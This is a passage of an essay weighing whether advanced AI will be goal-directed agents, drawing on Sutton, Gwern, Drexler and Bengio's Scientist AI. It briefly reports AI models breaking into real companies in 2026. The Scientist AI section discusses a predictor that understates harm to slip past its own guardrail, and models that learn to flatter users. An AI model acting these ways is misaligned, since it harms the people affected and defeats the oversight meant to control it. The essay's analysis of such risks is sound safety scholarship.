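The economist Brad DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts that computation plus general methods keep outperforming other approaches, but asks which problems are similar enough to search and learning for Sutton's lesson to apply. Sutton's cases all came with clear answers or final scores, but nobody has a comparable supply of scored examples for running a hospital.

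It is also risky to extrapolate from the most recent success. In 1997 that was a system that searched for ways to reach a written goal, and in 2012 it was a classifier, which had no goal to pursue. In 2017 it was AlphaZero, which combined search, self-play and an explicit objective, and by early 2023 it was a chatbot that had mostly learned to predict text. Someone who concluded in 2023 that goal-directed AI had failed would have reached the opposite conclusion by the same reasoning in 2017, and again by 2026, when the leading systems were agents trained by reward.

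### Why people keep building agents

History aside, there are practical reasons to expect goal-directed systems. Shah argues that people have goals and build AI to help achieve them, though this only requires the person and the AI *together* to be directed at a goal. For example, a person could decide each morning what needs doing, and the AI could plan only for that day. Shah also points out that pursuing a goal is one of the few known ways for a machine to find solutions no human has thought of. He gives less weight to the fact that intelligent animals pursue goals, since evolution produced all of those animals.

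The opposing idea is "Tool AI", which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, illustrated with Google Maps. The program scores possible routes and displays the best, and a person decides whether to drive it. Karnofsky says a tool and an agent can both calculate which action would maximise some quantity, but only the agent carries it out. A tool that does this calculation still contains most of an explicit goal-directed design.

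Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that this last step will not stay with people. The economic half of the argument uses Amdahl's law, which gives the gain from speeding up only part of a process:

overall speed-up = 1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Here *h* is the share of the time that a person takes, and *s* is the factor by which the machine's share speeds up. Suppose a one-hour job includes six minutes of human approval, so *h* = 0.1. If the AI becomes 100 times faster, the whole job becomes only about nine times faster, and the person accounts for 92% of the time. The owner therefore gains more from removing the person as the AI improves. Human checks may also stop improving the result. Gwern reports that in "advanced chess", where people choose among moves suggested by programs, the human contribution had become a source of mistakes by around 2007.

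The other half of the argument is that acting makes a system better at learning and reasoning. Suppose one of 1,024 successive versions of some software introduced a fault. A program that chooses each test based on the last result can find the fault in ten tests by halving the possibilities each time, while one that must fix its list of tests in advance may need 1,023. Gwern also argues, in what the essay calls a trivial proof, that the best agent is at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always decline to act and so behave as a tool.

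The proof compares the best possible systems rather than the ones that training will produce, so it is weaker than it looks. An agent has to learn when not to act, and the models that broke into real companies in 2026 had not learned this well enough. The software example also shows that a system can need only a little agency, since the program stops once it has found the fault. And much of a language model's ability comes from pretraining, during which it takes no actions. Gwern accepts a similar point, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex.

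The economic prediction has held up better. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, notes that AI companies are making their models more agentic because it makes business sense and their users want it. This demand means that money and research will go into agents, though it doesn't prove that they are the best design.

### Drexler's services

Two well-developed proposals would provide the benefits of advanced AI without an independent agent at the centre. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Eric Drexler (2019) describes the older one, "comprehensive AI services", a growing collection of systems that each perform some task, including developing new services. Translation is one of his examples. A translation system could become far better than any human and know a great deal about the world without having plans for it.

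Drexler treats agents as one class of service, and argues that a single general agent would offer "no compelling value" beyond what a collection of services provides. For a bridge, one service could propose designs, another could estimate costs, a third could look for faults, and people could choose. To the objection from Amdahl's law that human involvement would be a bottleneck, he replies that people can guide and monitor the work without slowing it by approving each step, and can intervene when something looks wrong.

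That answer works best for research and design, where a mistake on paper harms nobody. It is less reassuring when a system acts on live computers, because a monitor may detect a break-in only after it has happened. Drexler himself lists many risks, including that AI services could help people build dangerous agents, and says the conditions for avoiding agent-like behaviour need more study.

Drexler's forecast has held up fairly well on how people would first encounter powerful AI, but badly on how developers would build it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 441*, credits him with foreseeing, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of interacting services and not as one inscrutable agent. But Drexler expected developers to build broad abilities by combining well-focused ones. Instead, one general language model now translates, writes code and solves planning puzzles. A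 prompt turns it into a particular service, and running it in a loop makes it an agent.

Drexler's *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, from January 2026, keeps the central idea. It calls intelligence "a resource, not an entity", which people can steer through structured workflows without autonomous agents that have their own agendas. *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a sympathetic guide, traces much of this to his rejection of anthropomorphism. The framework is persuasive as an account of what is possible, but it is less clear why someone who wants a system to earn money on its own would choose a structured workflow if an agent needed less supervision.

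### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, wants to remove goals from the trained network itself. His nonprofit, LawZero, is developing a predictor called Scientist AI. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) divides agency into affordances (what a system can do), goal-directedness and intelligence, and proposes limiting the first two while increasing the third.

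*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the method. Before training, software rewrites ordinary text as records of who claimed what. "The lift is safe" becomes "on this date, the manufacturer claimed that the lift is safe", and whether the lift *is* safe becomes a separate question with an unknown answer. The predictor learns to give statements like "the lift is safe" the probability that the evidence supports. It should treat the manufacturer's claim as something to explain, whereas an ordinary language model learns to continue the claim in the same style.

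The second requirement is that nothing in training depends on what happens after people use a prediction. Training on user approval breaks this requirement, since a model can increase approval by flattering users. Bengio and colleagues call a training process that meets the requirement *consequence-invariant*.

A separate guardrail releases or withholds each answer. It uses the predictor to estimate the chance of harm with and without the answer, and withholds the answer if it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set threshold. If answering would raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to 1%, the log-odds would rise by 2.3, so a system with a threshold of 1 would withhold the answer.

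The danger is a predictor that understates harm to get past its own guardrail. Bengio and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training is very unlikely to produce one. The rough intuition is that causing a disaster would take many errors in the same direction. If it took 20 such errors, each with an independent one-in-ten chance, the chance of all 20 would be 10⁻²⁰. A single flaw that distorted all 20 answers together would invalidate this calculation. The proof therefore depends on the assumptions that dangerous predictors are rare to begin with and that training doesn't concentrate on them by accident.

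The paper specifies what the rewriting software must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. The safety argument also does not cover deliberate misuse or honest mistakes. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) calls the work a formal case resting on assumptions and proposes experiments to test them. According to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026), LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropists and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

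Scientist AI is evidence that serious researchers think prediction can be separated from goal pursuit. Bengio worries that current training produces goal pursuit too readily, so the project doesn't support the claim that goal-directed AI is unworkable. Its first use will be to monitor agents such as Claude and block their harmful actions. Where the system needs to act, Bengio and colleagues put the agency into explicit, auditable code that queries the predictor, which can make the whole system explicitly goal-directed. LawZero describes agentic extensions as a current research direction.

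### Three forecasts

Among people who expect AI to keep advancing, the main disagreement is over where the next large gains will come from.

| Forecast | What it predicts | What its rivals dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton: learning from experience | Systems that keep changing their weights as they act will overtake language models | That a language model is a bad starting point |
| LeCun: world models | Systems that learn from video how the world behaves, then plan, will overtake language models | That models trained mainly on text cannot get there |
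| Language models with more reinforcement learning | The present recipe will keep extending to longer and less tidy tasks | That no new architecture is needed |

Sutton thinks language models fit his own lesson only in part. In the 2026 interview with Javed, Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he calls them a positive example because they used enormous amounts of computation, and a negative one because they depend on a finite stock of human writing. He estimates that skilful use of language makes up 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He calls the plan to supplement human writing with synthetic data "a big mistake" because any simulated world is tiny compared with the real one. Javed adds that people still have to decide which synthetic data is good.

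Patel suggested to Sutton that a system could start from a language model and then learn from experience. Sutton agreed that this need not fail in principle, but said that in practice researchers who start from human knowledge get locked into it and "get their lunch eaten by the methods that are truly scalable". The self-taught version of AlphaGo overtook the one that began by imitating experts, which supports Sutton's view. But DeepSeek-R1 is evidence for Patel's, because its reinforcement learning started from a model that had already learned from human text.

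To stop new lessons from erasing old ones, Sutton and Javed would give every weight its own learning rate, so that most weights barely change on any one example. They would also keep adding randomly set units to the network, because ordinary training uses up the network's initial variety. They hope to make continual learning work well within a couple of years. Javed says their longer-term target, a trillion-weight system that runs on 20 watts, is impossible with present technology. He also expects performance to get worse before it gets better, which makes the forecast hard to refute in the short run.

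Sutton told Sequoia Capital that AI has no instances of learning a model of the world and then planning with it, though he allowed that there might be the odd exception. MuZero did this in 2019, and V-JEPA 2 and RoboJEPA have done it with robot arms. Javed's narrower claim, that no system does it with abstractions it discovered itself, is easier to defend. MuZero learns its own description of each state but still plans one ordinary move at a time.

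LeCun agrees with Sutton that agents should plan with a learned model, but they disagree about where the model should come from. Sutton wants the agent to learn it from its own actions and their results, while LeCun's group trains it mostly on video. According to Dina, LeCun said at a conference in Paris in July 2026 that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. The robot results give this some support, since V-JEPA 2 learned mostly from video and needed few robot recordings. But its successor still did worse than instruction-following policies at pick-and-place, and AMI Labs has published nothing that would settle the disagreement.

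The third forecast has the best recent record. Language models caught up with a leading classical planner, and they went from finishing tasks that take a person hours to finishing ones that reportedly take a week. These gains came without a new way of learning on the job, which counts against any claim that such systems were about to stall. But the gains don't refute Sutton or LeCun on the points those two care about most. The weights of a deployed model still seldom change, the fastest progress has been on tasks that a computer can check, and long plans in the physical world remain difficult for every approach.

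All three forecasts include a goal. Sutton's agent has a reward, LeCun's has a written cost function, and a language model has both the reward from its training and the instruction in its prompt. The forecasts would differ on which system would do best at delivering parcels for six months in a building none of them had seen, though nobody has run that comparison. Sutton would expect the robot whose weights changed with every trip to win. LeCun would back the one that could best predict what doors, trolleys and people do next, and the third camp would back a language model that kept good notes.
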